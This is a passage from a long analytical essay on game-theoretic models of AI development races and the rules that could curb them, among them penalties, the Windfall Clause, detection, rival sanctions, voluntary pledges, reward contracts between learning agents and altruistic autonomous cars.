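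As at the merge, a penalty after an accident has to be far larger than a charge. When p is 0.6, one Unsafe round leads to a setback only one time in 15, and the penalty needed to cancel the round's advantage against a Safe rival is about 660 points. When p is 0.9, it is about 400. No player in a nine-round race can earn more than 121.6 points, and a setback takes everything the player has earned, so a penalty limited to those earnings would change nothing. Whether a penalty works here therefore depends on Shavell's question of whether those responsible can pay in full.

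### Where the calculation stops applying

Players in the real game do not know when the race will end. If it ends after five rounds, one Unsafe round is a fifth of the total, so it carries an 18 per cent chance of a setback when p is 0.9, rather than 10 per cent. Against a Safe rival, the Unsafe player still averages 87 points, compared with 55 for staying Safe, so the temptation to play Unsafe remains.

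Uncertainty about the end also makes it more useful to respond to what a rival has done. Fernández Domingos and Han analyse four strategies, two of which copy the rival's previous action. When p is 0.9, the only equilibrium among the four is for both players to start Safe and then copy each other, so they stay Safe throughout. Reciprocity could therefore prevent some of the escalation in the table without changing the prize. When p is 0.1 or 0.6, the equilibrium strategies still lead to constant Unsafe play. People who played the game for money often chose Unsafe at all three values of p.

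A more serious limit is that the game contains only private risk, which is why a share of the prize gives players a reason to be careful. If every setback fell on outsiders instead, players under an equal split would gain 1.4 points from each Unsafe round and lose nothing, so both would play Unsafe throughout. A rule-maker would then need to charge for speed as well as split the prize.

The calculation also assumes that both players know the rule from the start and believe it will apply. A player who expects the winner to keep the prize despite the rule will play as if the contest were winner-take-all. This is a particular problem for agreements to share profits that do not yet exist.

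### Sharing very large AI profits

The best-known proposal of this kind is *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), which suggests that AI firms sign a binding promise to give away part of any profits larger than any firm has ever earned. The suggested threshold is about 1 per cent of the world's annual economic output. The proposal's main aims were to spread the wealth from AI and support people who lost their jobs to it, not to make development safer.

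Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets. A firm would give away none of its profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of profits between 1 and 10 per cent of world output, and 50 per cent of anything above that. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 per cent of world output, so it would have owed nothing. In an example set in 2060, a firm with profits of $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would give away about $488 billion, or roughly a tenth of its profits.

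*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines how such a promise would affect a race. It adds the promise to the model from the earlier *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a disaster leaves every team with nothing and enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's win. The two new parameters are the share of the prize that the winner pledges to give away and donation enmity, which measures how much the teams dislike the way the money is spent. When donation enmity is 0, teams value a donation as much as winning the money themselves, and when it is 1, they value a donation no more than a disaster.

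In the earlier example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, and the leader's safety level is only 0.3. Suppose both have pledged half the prize and donation enmity is 0.4, so each team gets 60 per cent of the value of any money donated. A safe win is then worth 0.8 to the winner and 0.3 to the loser, instead of 1 and 0. Because the loser has more to lose from a disaster and less to gain from overtaking, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.48, and the chance of disaster falls to 52 per cent.

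More generally, Bova and colleagues show that a clause acts on safety as if it multiplied the enmity between teams by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τd),

where τ is the pledged share and d is donation enmity. In the example, this factor is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, and the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the reduced enmity.

The formula also implies that making the winner destroy part of the prize would not change anyone's safety level. The destroyed part would be worth nothing to anyone, so d would be 1, and the factor would also be 1 for any pledge short of the whole prize. The winner's prize would be smaller, but the loser's stake in avoiding disaster would shrink in the same proportion. If the winner had to destroy the whole prize, the teams would have no reason to prefer a safe outcome to a disaster. As in the nine-round game, sharing makes players safer because the losers have something to protect.

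### How much a firm would have to pledge

The pledge has to be large. In the example with a lead of 0.3, the leader takes every precaution only if the pledge reaches about 80 per cent. Giving away a tenth of the prize, as in the 2060 example from O'Keefe and colleagues, would raise the leader's safety level only from 0.30 to 0.32. Even at the highest profits, the share pledged under their schedule stays below half. A clause designed to spread wealth could therefore do so effectively but barely slow a race.

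A large pledge can still be in the firms' own interest. In the same example, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.30 to 0.68 under the 80 per cent pledge, because it no longer faces a 70 per cent chance of disaster. The other team's expected payoff rises from 0 to 0.48. Bova and colleagues find that firms generally have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, since there is more risk to remove. They warn policymakers not to make a race more dangerous to win support for a clause, because the agreement might then fail or be weaker than planned.

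How much of the prize a clause must take depends on when firms sign it. If they sign before they know who is ahead, only a pledge of the whole prize guarantees full safety, because they may turn out to be almost level. In a race of moderate danger between two firms, Bova and colleagues calculate that both would accept a full pledge if donation enmity was at most about 0.4. If firms sign after learning their positions, they can choose the smallest pledge that makes the leader fully safe. But a leader with a comfortable lead already takes every precaution, so a clause would cost it money without making it safer.

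In the analysis by Bova and colleagues, the clause also takes effect only once every competitor has signed. This removes the temptation to keep one's own profits while others pledge theirs, but it also lets any single firm block the agreement. A firm could do so because it expects to win easily or because it dislikes the causes the money would support.

Bova and colleagues describe an early clause as highly credible because firms would seldom want to leave it once they learned their positions. But the winner could still refuse to pay after the race, when it has already benefited from its rivals' restraint and faces no penalty in the model for breaking its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such large profits would be among the most powerful actors in the world and might use that power to escape its obligations. Their suggestions include giving the recipients an ownership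 stake in the firm and counting the profits of its subsidiaries. If rivals doubt that such measures will work, the clause will slow them less during the race.

### Does sharing weaken effort?

Developers may put less effort into earning money if they have to give much of it away. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that profits on this scale are so unlikely that they make up very little of a firm's expected value today. Their schedule also leaves the firm at least half of every additional dollar. They add that less innovation isn't always a loss, since firms don't bear all the harm their inventions cause.

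The first reply weakens the case that the clause would reduce racing. If the prize is too remote to affect how hard firms work, it is probably too remote to explain why they cut corners, and sharing it would change little. Bova and colleagues offer a partial answer, arguing that a clause signed now will start to matter when firms see transformative AI as plausible, and that this is also when the pressure to cut corners begins. But by then the pledge would also have a real cost, and its effect on effort would no longer be small.

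Neither the nine-round game nor the model used by Bova and colleagues can show how large that effect would be. Players in the game must choose Safe or Unsafe and cannot stop working, so no one can collect 50 points from an equal split for doing nothing. In the other model, each team's capability is fixed before the race begins. The game does show that safe play would delay any public benefit from the technology, since two Safe players advance 9 steps in nine rounds and two Unsafe players advance 13.5. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, a research agenda by Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), still lists windfall-sharing among the policies that models of AI development should examine.

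Investors could also undo the effect by moving their money to firms that have not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues take this objection seriously because such a shift would favour the least cooperative developer. They suggest that a firm could donate shares instead of cash and sell new investors a class of shares with a stronger claim on the windfall. This would protect the firm's ability to raise money but restore part of the private reward for winning. They write that a clause might not be worth pursuing if careful economic analysis showed that it would unavoidably create perverse incentives.

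## Sanctions, detection and commitments

The charges in the nine-round game require someone who sees every Unsafe round and can penalise the player for it. Real inspectors miss violations, and competitors may not enforce a rule if doing so slows them down. A regulator may also not know how dangerous a technology is, and so may penalise risks that were worth taking. Whether a rule can remove the gain from racing therefore depends on who monitors the competitors and what penalties they can impose.

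### The chance of getting caught

An agent that maximises its average payoff will give up an Unsafe action only if the probability of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the action's gain. In the merge example, Unsafe earned a car 3 points more than Safe. If a roadside camera catches one Unsafe action in five, the fine has to exceed 15 points, because 0.2 × 15 = 3. If the camera catches one in twenty, the fine has to exceed 60 points.

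A regulator can make up for weak inspection with heavier fines, but only up to the amount the agent can pay. In the nine-round game with a setback risk of 0.6, a charge of about 44 points deters the first Unsafe round. If observers noticed only a quarter of such rounds, the charge would have to rise to about 176 points, which is more than any player can earn in the whole race.

The race in rounds from *To regulate or not* includes a simple form of detection, which the earlier figures left out. In each round, an Unsafe developer has some probability of being found out. Customers then reject its product and it earns no income that round, while a rival that escapes detection collects the whole market's income.

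Being found out hardly matters in a short race. At a setback probability of 0.6, an Unsafe developer facing a Safe one averages 61 points a round if it is never found out. If it is found out every round, it still averages 60, because it loses its current income but keeps its chance of the prize. Playing Safe would earn it 51. A penalty would have to be about 10 points per Unsafe round to remove that advantage, or 50 points per caught round if inspectors caught one in five. Against an Unsafe rival, the advantage is about 30 points, so the penalty would have to be three times as large. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher version, in which a developer found out once loses its income in all later rounds too, and the result for the short race was the same.

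Detection has much more effect in a long race, where developers compete mainly for current income. With a setback probability of 0.4, the same income and costs as before, and no monitoring, imitation favours developers that always play Unsafe over those that always play Safe. Detecting Unsafe developers in slightly more than a quarter of rounds is enough to reverse this. At that level of detection, though, two Unsafe developers would still earn about 1.1 points a round each, compared with 1 for two Safe ones, so monitoring makes developers more careful than is in their own interest. Han and colleagues conclude that less monitoring would sometimes be better in long races.

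Regulators also need an incentive to detect unsafe behaviour. *Both eyes open* (2023) models a market of competing regulators and compares two ways of paying them. A bounty for catching unsafe companies works badly because some companies behave safely whenever their regulator is competent. A competent regulator therefore earns no bounty from them to cover the cost of doing its job well. "Vigilant" pay rewards regulators for the service they offer and penalises those that let unsafe companies onto the market undetected. This deters much more unsafe behaviour, although some regulators still don't invest in doing the job well and some unsafe companies remain.

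The cost of monitoring also matters. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models AI creators and the users who must decide whether to rely on them. In this model, creators have a robust reason to behave safely only if monitoring stays affordable and the penalties are meaningful. Low-cost monitoring is not enough when the penalty is trivial, as the short race above shows.

### Rivals as enforcers

Competitors may be able to punish each other without a regulator. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han and colleagues add a developer that always plays Safe and slows down any rival that has just played Unsafe. It might do so by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate. The sanction takes effect in the next round and also slows the punisher. Because speed decides who wins the prize, slowing a rival directly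 reduces its gain from racing, while taking away a round's income does not.

Without sanctions and with an Unsafe speed of 1.5, imitation selects Safe only above a setback probability of 0.78. If a sanction slows both sides by 1, the punisher stops and the Unsafe rival continues at 0.5, so the rival needs 198 rounds to finish instead of 67. The prize is then worth much less per round, and punishing beats Unsafe once the setback probability exceeds 0.60. If the sanction slows both sides by 1.5, neither ever finishes. An Unsafe developer can then win only against other Unsafe developers, and the threshold drops to 0.33, the probability above which Safe is better for both developers.

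Han and colleagues also model rewards, in which a Safe developer speeds up a rival that has just played Safe, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, and gives up some of its own speed. The table applies their formulas to a race of 100 rounds with a very large prize.

| What the Safe developer does | Effect on the other's speed | Effect on its own speed | Beats Unsafe when the setback probability exceeds |
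|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Punishes Unsafe play | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.67 |
| Punishes Unsafe play | −1 | −1 | 0.60 |
| Punishes Unsafe play | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.33 |
| Rewards Safe play | +1 | −1 | 0.78 |
| Rewards Safe play | +3 | −1.5 | 0.44 |

A reward helps only if the developer receiving it gains more speed than the developer giving it loses. In the last row, two developers that reward each other both move at a speed of 2.5, compared with 1.5 for an Unsafe developer. The reward works because it makes careful development faster than unsafe development. That would be welcome, but such a large gain in speed is a lot to expect from exchanging knowledge and staff.

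In a race, punishment can work even when it hurts the punisher as much as the offender, because it only has to keep the offender from reaching the prize quickly. In ordinary models of cooperation, punishment helps only if it does the punisher little harm.

But punishers don't last, because once Unsafe players have disappeared, a Safe developer that never punishes earns exactly as much as one that would. The population can then drift towards these passive players, and Unsafe play can spread again because nobody punishes it. Rewards are even less stable, because a Safe developer that accepts help without giving any earns more than one that gives it. Developers that give rewards are therefore rare in the model, but they still help Safe play spread, because they displace Unsafe players before ordinary Safe players displace them. When developers race even though it is against their joint interest,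 sanctions reduce Unsafe play at least as much as rewards do, except where giving a reward lowers the giver's payoff a lot but raises the recipient's by far more.

Also, only Safe developers in the model can slow rivals, and they slow only Unsafe ones. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a company might slow a competitor, for example with a cyberattack, for worse reasons than safety. A rule that relied on companies to sanction each other would need some way to distinguish sanctions for unsafe development from sabotage.

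### Over-regulation

An effective sanction can leave developers worse off. At a setback probability of 0.2, developers do better if both play Unsafe. If a punisher can cut an Unsafe rival's speed by 1 while reducing its own by only 0.3, the punisher moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the punisher finishes first and takes the prize. Punishing then beats Unsafe at every setback probability, including those at which both developers would be better off racing. When the population moves to Safe play, each developer loses about 11 points a round.

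Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, and they find it in the low-risk region whenever sanctions are strong and place little burden on whoever imposes them. Rewards don't have this effect in their model, so they suggest rewards where nobody yet knows how risky a technology is, and strong sanctions where the risk is known to be high, as with new aircraft or medical products. But good evidence about risk is often available only once a technology is in wide use, when it is harder to control.

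As in the original race model, these comparisons include only the developers' payoffs. If setbacks also harm the public, a sanction that lowers each developer's payoff by 11 points a round may still be worthwhile.

### When some developers matter more than others

In the models so far, every developer is equally likely to race every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates the same race on different networks of up to about 1,000 developers. On a square lattice, each developer races only its four neighbours. In a scale-free network, most developers have few rivals but a small number of hubs have very many. A developer's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races, and developers copy successful neighbours.

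The lattice made almost no difference. Scale-free networks substantially reduced Unsafe play in short races, including in the region where racing is against developers' joint interest, though they didn't eliminate it there. The effect almost disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of rivals. The effect therefore seems to depend on well-connected developers also being richer, which makes others more likely to imitate them.

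A regulator might use this by focusing on the hubs. Cimpeanu and colleagues forced the most connected developers to play Safe regardless of their payoffs. In a short race with a setback probability of 0.5, Unsafe play fell sharply across the network once the hubs played Safe, and forcing less connected developers to do the same had progressively less effect. With a setback probability of 0.1, where Unsafe play was better for the developers, the same intervention reduced it much more gradually. Targeting a few large developers would be cheaper to monitor than a rule for everybody and less likely to over-regulate.

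In long races, one permanently Safe developer out of 1,000, placed at the largest hub, was usually enough to make the entire population Safe, even where developers would have done better by taking risks. Without intervention, scale-free networks sometimes increased Unsafe play in long races where Safe play was better for the group.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the most advanced AI systems. A handful of companies that all compete directly with each other looks more like the original model, where everyone races everyone, than like a network with a few hubs and hundreds of small firms. The results may be more useful for the wider industry that builds products on those systems.

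### Pledges that bind only those who sign

Another response to over-regulation is to let developers choose whether the rule applies to them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who can each offer to play Safe before their race begins. The agreement stands only if both accept. If a developer signs and then plays Unsafe, either the other signatory or an outside institution imposes a sanction that slows the violator down. A developer that refuses to sign may play Unsafe without sanction.

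Committed developers in this model play Safe with each other and Unsafe with anyone who refuses to commit. A developer that refuses therefore escapes the penalty but doesn't benefit from its rival's promise to be careful.

With the earlier payoffs and a setback probability of 0.6, two developers that sign and keep the agreement average 51 points each, minus a small cost of making it. A developer that refuses to sign faces an Unsafe rival and averages 30.8 points, as in any other race between two Unsafe developers. If signatories stayed Safe against everybody, a developer would earn 61 points by refusing, more than by signing, and the objection would be right.

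At a setback probability of 0.2, the comparison reverses. Two signatories still earn 51 each, but two developers that refuse earn 61.6, so refusal spreads. Whether the agreement takes hold therefore depends on the risk, without anybody having to estimate it. Han and colleagues find that developers who openly refuse and play Unsafe dominate when risk is low. Those who sign, keep their word and punish cheats take over at the lower end of the middle range of risk, and at higher risk most developers play Safe without needing an agreement. An outside institution that punishes only broken pledges gets similar results, but one that punishes all Unsafe play over-regulates when risk is low.

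A developer can still sign the pledge, race anyway and hope that the sanction is weak. If punishing a cheat brings the punisher to a standstill but only slows the cheat to a speed of 0.5, the cheat still wins the prize eventually, and some cheats survive in the population. Cheats do much worse when punishing them slows the punisher only a little. In the model, a signatory also always notices when the other has played Unsafe. If inspection is patchy, the detection condition applies to a broken pledge as it does to any other offence.

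*Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023) concludes that companies should be able to opt out of safety agreements without repercussions. In the model, however, a company that opts out does suffer a repercussion, because its rival then races it. The threat of racing is less attractive when setbacks harm outsiders, since one company's refusal would expose them to two Unsafe developers instead of one. The threat is also harder to carry out with more than two competitors. If four companies sign and a fifth refuses, the four must either tolerate the fifth or abandon their own agreement. Han and colleagues expect their main results to hold for larger groups but leave agreements among several developers to future work.

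These models also tend to give the winner the whole prize. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han and colleagues note that several advanced AI systems might coexist instead. Coming first would then be worth less, so a given sanction would be more effective and signatories would have less to lose if somebody refused to sign.

### What AI companies promised in 2026

In 2026, AI companies made statements about their pace that have some features of these commitments. In February, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

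This is close to what a committed developer does in the model when its rival refuses to sign. It also fits *Racing to the Precipice*, in which only a team with a comfortable lead can take every precaution. But the condition makes the promise harder to check, because an outsider would need to know how adequate the safeguards were and how far ahead the company was. Competitors keep much of that information private.

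On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. According to the news agency ANI, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies could keep that promise without slowing down, because it affects only what outsiders can see.

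In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei had made his call while METR was still doing its assessment, so most of that year came before his essay. The finding therefore can't show whether Anthropic changed course afterwards.

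METR had unusually good access. According to a statement by the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), this included interviews with researchers and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and METR was free to reach its own conclusions. He acknowledged that Anthropic had redacted a lot, which made METR's work harder for others to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that explaining the speed-up might help other companies go faster. The second reason is a problem for any agreement on pace, because the information that would prove a company was complying could also help its rivals to race. McCandlish described this work as separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had promised.

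Companies kept releasing new models after the September statements. In mid-November, Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* listed Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, two GPT-6.2 models from OpenAI and two new models from Google. But releases are a poor measure of the pace of development, because a company can release a model long after training it, and nobody knows how many models would have been released without the statements.

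OpenAI then published figures that were easier to compare, showing how the perplexity of its models had changed over the years. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Zvi reported in *AI #196* that OpenAI asked other companies to publish their figures and proposed using the measure to help set the pace. A week later, he reported in *AI #197* that OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. By then, Amodei had published a second essay, with a five-part plan for legislation and an account of steps Anthropic had taken on its own.

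If several companies published comparable figures, each could more easily notice when another was speeding up. They would still have to agree on a limit and a penalty for exceeding it. The commitment model includes a sanction from the start for signatories that race, and without it nothing would deter them from breaking the agreement.

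## Contracts and shared rewards for learning agents

A company can sign a safety pledge and race anyway, because the pledge doesn't change what the company wants. A designer can write the agreement into the reward of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, so that the agent loses points for racing and gains nothing by breaking the agreement. Researchers can therefore use such agents to test directly the second and third premises, that a rule can remove the gain from racing and that agents then behave differently.

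### How a formal contract works

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) let agents make this kind of agreement before a game starts. One agent proposes a contract that sets how much reward will pass between the agents for each action in each situation. The contract applies only if all the others accept it. Otherwise, the agents play for the original rewards. The transfers are zero-sum, so any reward one agent gives up goes to the others. Agents can still choose any action, and the contract changes only their rewards.

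The paper's example is a prisoner's dilemma with negative payoffs, in which a defector must give the other player 1.5 points. If both defect, the transfers cancel out. The table shows one player's payoff.

| The player's action | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a cooperator | −1 | −1 |
| Defects against a cooperator | 0 | −1.5 |
| Cooperates with a defector | −3 | −1.5 |
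| Defects against a defector | −2 | −2 |

Defecting is always better by 1 point without the contract, but cooperating is always better by half a point with it, so cooperation becomes the dominant action. Both players have a reason to sign because each gets −1 under the contract and −2 without it. Once they have signed, neither defects, so the contract's penalty is never applied.

Any transfer above 1 point would have the same effect. In the merge example, where Unsafe earns a car 3 points more than Safe, the transfer would have to be more than 3 points. That matches the earlier charge on Unsafe actions, except that the points go to the other car and no regulator has to impose the transfer.

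Agents need to commit to transferring reward in advance because a selfish agent that already has what it wanted has no reason to give anything in return. Earlier researchers had let agents give each other reward whenever they liked, but Christoffersen and colleagues note that such gifts cannot change a game's equilibria. Promises to take a particular action are also of limited use, because an agent will make one only if it gains from the resulting play. In a game called Cleanup, for instance, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if an agent cleans a nearby river. The cleaner earns nothing for its work, so it would not promise to clean without a reward, but a contract can give it one for each piece of rubbish it removes.

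### What contracts can guarantee

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts can resolve any dilemma of this kind if three conditions hold. Every agent must see the full state of the game, only one agent may make proposals, and the set of possible contracts must be rich enough. In the general case, "rich enough" means that a contract can attach a transfer to every combination of situation and actions, up to a limit of

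R/(1 − γ),

where R is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, the value in their experiments, the limit is 100 times R.

Under these conditions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest total reward the agents could achieve. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its strategy at any point in the game, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out. The proof relies on a contract that fines any agent that departs from the best joint plan, and the fine is large enough that the agent cannot gain by departing.

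Applying the fine requires knowing which agent departed from the plan. Observing every agent's actions would show this. If each agent's departure would leave the game in a visibly different state, observing the states is enough, and a much smaller set of contracts is sufficient. Both methods may fail when two cars collide while merging, because it may be unclear which car cut in.

The fine also has to be collectable. A simulated agent's reward can fall as low as the contract requires, but a real company can pay only a limited amount. The same limit weakened accident penalties in the nine-round race.

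More importantly for accidents, the total reward in the theorem covers only the agents in the game, not bystanders such as pedestrians. If two cars would jointly earn the most by speeding past a crossing, a contract would help them do it.

### Who gets the benefit

The agent that proposes the contract can keep nearly all of the gain. In the merge example, two cars without a contract both play Unsafe and earn 1 point each. With a contract, they both play Safe and earn 5 each. The proposer can add a signing fee of just under 4 points, which leaves the other car with slightly more than 1, so it still does better by accepting. The proposer ends up with almost 9.

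This happens because the proposer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so each of the other agents compares it only with playing without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that this may not matter in a fleet of robots with one owner but is clearly unfair in other settings. A designer could limit the size of the transfers, but this might also rule out the contracts that produce the highest total reward.

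Letting several agents make proposals doesn't solve the problem, because the guarantee can then fail. An agent may act to improve its position before another agent makes an offer. In traffic, an agent could block a lane in order to be offered more for clearing it, and the contract would then reward the behaviour it was meant to stop.

### Paying cars to let an ambulance through

Christoffersen and colleagues also tested contracts in Emergency Merge, a simulated traffic game in which an ambulance comes up behind a group of cars approaching a merge. Each agent controls how hard its vehicle accelerates or brakes. Every vehicle loses points at each time step until it reaches the end of the road beyond the merge, with the ambulance losing 100 per step and each car only 1. The cars can travel at no more than a quarter of the ambulance's top speed. Selfish cars hurry to the merge and hold up the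 ambulance.

In the version with eight agents, saving the ambulance one step adds 100 points to the total reward, while delaying all seven cars by one step subtracts 7. Yielding therefore raises the total unless it delays every car by more than about 14 steps for each step the ambulance saves. But the cars only lose points by yielding, so they have no reason to yield unless somebody compensates them.

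Under the contract, the ambulance proposes a rate between 0 and 100, and the cars accept or refuse. When the ambulance crosses the merge, it gives each car behind it points equal to the rate multiplied by the distance between them. Each car still ahead gives the ambulance points by the same formula. At a rate of 2, a car 5 units behind would receive 10 points and a car 5 units ahead would give up 10.

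Christoffersen and colleagues ran the game with two, four and eight agents, repeating the training five times in each case. They tried two ways of training agents to use contracts. One applied a standard reinforcement learning method to the game with contracts added. The other, called MOCA, first gave agents practice under randomly chosen contracts, so they could learn what each contract was worth before learning which to propose and accept.

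For comparison, they trained some agents separately to maximise their own rewards, and others that could also make gifts at any step. They also trained a central controller to drive all the vehicles and maximise the total reward. With both kinds of contract training, agents earned more in total than with separate training or gifts, and about as much as the central controller. The paper shows these results in bar charts, without exact figures.

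The experiment measured total reward, not collisions. Christoffersen and colleagues assumed that other software would stop cars before they collided and would manage the merge. Since the ambulance's delay counts 100 times as much as a car's, the higher totals probably mean that the ambulance got through sooner. The result supports the claim that agents stop rushing when a rule rewards waiting, but it cannot show that fewer would crash.

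Contracts also worked in a prisoner's dilemma with up to eight players. Agents with contracts reached the highest possible total reward, while separately trained agents and those that could make gifts did not. In Cleanup with four or eight agents, standard training with contracts fell short, but practice under random contracts closed the gap. In a two-agent game about harvesting apples, separate training earned the most of any method, because the field was so large that the agents rarely interfered with each other and there was no dilemma for a contract to resolve.

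These agents changed their behaviour because they had trained with contracts in force. Nine-tenths of MOCA's training goes to learning to act under different contracts. For learned controllers, the third premise therefore depends on retraining or on earlier training to respond to a range of rules.

### A planner instead of a proposer

Someone outside the game could set the payments instead. Christoffersen and colleagues call such designs Stackelberg learning, after the economic model in which a leader moves first and others respond. A planner chooses a payment scheme, the agents learn to do as well as they can under it, and the planner then adjusts the scheme to improve the results.

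In the merge example, a planner might start with a small charge for playing Unsafe. At 1 or 2 points, both cars would still end up playing Unsafe, and the planner would see no benefit. Above 3 points, both would switch to Safe and their total would rise from 2 points to 10. A planner that tried only small charges could give up too early. It might do better by watching how the cars learn, since their drift towards Unsafe should slow as the charge approaches 3.

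The planner could also add 3 points or slightly more for each Safe action. But it would then have to give both cars points at every merge, while with a charge, neither car loses points once both have stopped playing Unsafe. In a stag hunt, the planner could eventually withdraw the scheme, because two cars that had learned to play Safe would have no reason to change. In a prisoner's dilemma, the cars would go back to racing without it.

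The planner's goal can include the safety of pedestrians, unlike a contract between the cars. But the planner needs the authority to impose payments without consent, and a way to learn how agents will respond before their responses endanger anyone.

### The smallest share that ends the race

Another way to change the incentives is to have each agent give the other a fixed share of its earnings. A designer who wants to interfere as little as possible could look for the smallest share that makes Safe the better choice.

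Let that share be x in the merge example. Against a Safe rival, a car that plays Unsafe earns 8 points and the rival loses 2. After sharing, the car has

8(1 − x) − 2x = 8 − 10x.

If both play Safe, sharing changes nothing and each keeps 5. Safe is therefore better once x exceeds 0.3. The threshold is the same against an Unsafe rival, so the cars need to share just over 30 per cent of their rewards. The corresponding figure is one third in the prisoner's dilemma used by Christoffersen and colleagues.

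If collisions harmed only outsiders, the cars would have to share half of their rewards just to become indifferent between Safe and Unsafe.

### Giving weight to other drivers

Designers can produce the same effect without moving any reward between agents, by training each agent to value what happens to others. Psychologists describe how much a person cares about others' outcomes with an angle called social value orientation, usually written φ. Applied to a car, it gives

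reward = own reward × cos φ + others' reward × sin φ.

At 0 degrees the car counts only its own reward. At 45 degrees it weights its own reward and others' rewards equally, and at 90 degrees it counts only others' rewards. The table applies the formula to the merge example.

| The car's choice | Reward at φ = 0 | Reward at φ = 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Safe against a Safe rival | 5 | 7.1 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 8 | 4.2 |
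| Safe against an Unsafe rival | −2 | 4.2 |
| Unsafe against an Unsafe rival | 1 | 1.4 |

At 0 degrees, the payoffs are unchanged and Unsafe is better. At 45 degrees, Safe is better by about 2.8 points whatever the rival does. The better choice switches from Unsafe to Safe at about 23 degrees, where the car values its rival's points at three-sevenths of its own. The 30 per cent share gives the same condition, since 30 is three-sevenths of 70.

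Social value orientation removes the gain from racing only from the agent's reward calculation. A car that pushes ahead still arrives earlier, and its passenger still benefits. This matters when owners choose how their cars behave.

### Making room on a highway

In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in a simulated merge. Four automated cars drove along a highway among 20 simulated human drivers while another vehicle tried to join from a ramp. One part of each car's reward depended on its own speed, the distance it covered and how smoothly it drove. The part based on other vehicles included a large bonus when the vehicle on the ramp merged successfully.

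Toghi and colleagues set up the traffic so that no single car could make enough room. Typically, one car had to slow down and hold back the traffic behind it while the cars in front sped up. The automated cars shared sensor data but could not share their plans. After training the cars, the researchers tested them in 2,000 new drives.

When the automated cars were purely selfish, most merges by a simulated human driver failed. When the merging vehicle was also automated, it took more risks to find a gap, but more than a third of merges still failed. The paper gives exact results for a simulated human driver trying to join a highway with one or four altruistic cars.

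| Altruistic cars on the highway | Failed merges | Drives with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All four | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

The large fall in crashes depends on a rule of the simulation. Vehicles could not stop on the ramp, so any that failed to merge hit a barrier at the end. With four altruistic cars, fewer failed merges account for all but 0.6 points of the 12.8-point fall in crashes. On a real ramp, some of those vehicles would have braked and waited. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that altruistic cars make room for merging vehicles than that they would prevent five-sixths of real collisions.

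*Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) reports a related test that used a different learning method to compare selfish cars (an angle of 0 degrees) with altruistic ones (45 degrees). With altruistic cars on the highway, the merging vehicle typically travelled about 450 metres. With selfish ones, it usually crashed after about 220 metres or got stuck on the ramp. The benefit therefore did not depend on one training method, though both tests used simple models of human drivers.

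### Why complete altruism is worse

Toghi and colleagues trained cars at a range of angles between 0 and 90 degrees and looked for the angle that led to the fewest crashes and failed merges, counting both equally. The best angle lay between the extremes. *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) also reports that too much altruism makes traffic flow worse.

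This may be because, under the formula, a car at 90 degrees gives no weight to its own speed or smoothness. It would give up 3 points of its own to bring another driver 1, even though this lowers their combined total. At 45 degrees, it would refuse that trade because it values its own points and the other driver's equally.

*RACE-SM* (Poots, 2024) applies this to driving. Here the altruistic agent is the merging car, which has to find a gap among simulated human drivers, some of whom won't make room. It considers the interests of the vehicles immediately in front of and behind the gap. Poots ran 100 merges at each of three angles, in medium traffic.

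| Result in 100 merges | φ = 0 | φ = 45 degrees | φ = 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
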